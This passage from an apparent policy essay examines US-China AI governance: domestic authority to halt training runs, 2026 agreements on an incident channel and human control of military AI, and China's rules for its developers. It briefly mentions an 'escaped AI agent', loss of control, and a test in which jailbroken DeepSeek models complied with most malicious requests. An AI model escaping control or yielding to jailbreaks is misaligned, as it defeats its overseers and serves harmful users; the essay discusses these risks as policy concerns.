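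A government needs authority over its own developers before it can make credible promises to other countries about them. American officials cannot assure China that no American developer will pass a certain threshold if they have no settled power to stop a training run. A domestic law granting that power would allow them to offer this assurance. This gives a developer a good reason to ask for such a law even if China is still racing, provided that the initial delay is short enough to keep *d* below 1.

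Congress could also let officials relax the limits if a foreign rival caught up. That would protect American developers from a large *d*, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so a body such as CAISI would have to measure the gap independently.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and China talked about AI throughout 2026. In May they agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). They were still far from anything like a treaty. Before the next round, a consultant told Reuters that he expected negotiators to try to settle basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

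When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, China and the US set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, though China's statement gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

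Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, as The Straits Times noted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and, by Bessent's account, agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips unresolved but expected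 to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not slow either country's developers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not sign their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles until 1972. If Amodei is right about how soon AI could become dangerous, a similar nine-year delay would be far too long.

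Wider diplomacy has so far produced mostly statements of concern. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. The declaration recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on development.

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and he has welcomed the incident channel. This makes sense if the controls preserve enough of a lead for American developers to slow down safely while diplomats negotiate. But China has little reason to accept a limit that would leave it permanently in second place. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, as Asia Times (2026) reported. A serious agreement would probably have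 to offer China something, perhaps better access to chips in exchange for inspections, and that would conflict at least partly with keeping the export controls.

### How China directs its own developers

China already has much of the authority over its developers that American officials lack. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models with banks of questions and requires a model to refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer.

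Most of these tests concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar problems, so they reveal little about whether a model could escape its developer's control. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that involve no service to the public, so the main gap in American oversight exists in China too. Chinese officials published a voluntary framework in September 2025 that discussed loss of control, but it did not limit the pace of development.

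The Chinese state has slowed some developers for reasons other than safety. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The company ran into technical problems with the chips and had to go back to Nvidia's for training, which delayed the model. Officials wanted to make China less dependent on American technology, and the delay did not lead to extra safety work.

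In other ways the Chinese state pushes for speed. A national plan published in August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% of their potential use by 2027. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, according to Asia Times, which should help its models spread.

There is little evidence that state direction has made Chinese models safer against serious misuse. CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that, under a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a rival government and the models it tested are now old, but the gap was very large.

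The Chinese example suggests that state control does not by itself make developers cautious, but that Beijing could impose a slowdown quickly if it wanted one. That power would help an international agreement. It would also let Beijing order a developer to continue in secret, and the developer could not sue or refuse in public as Anthropic did.
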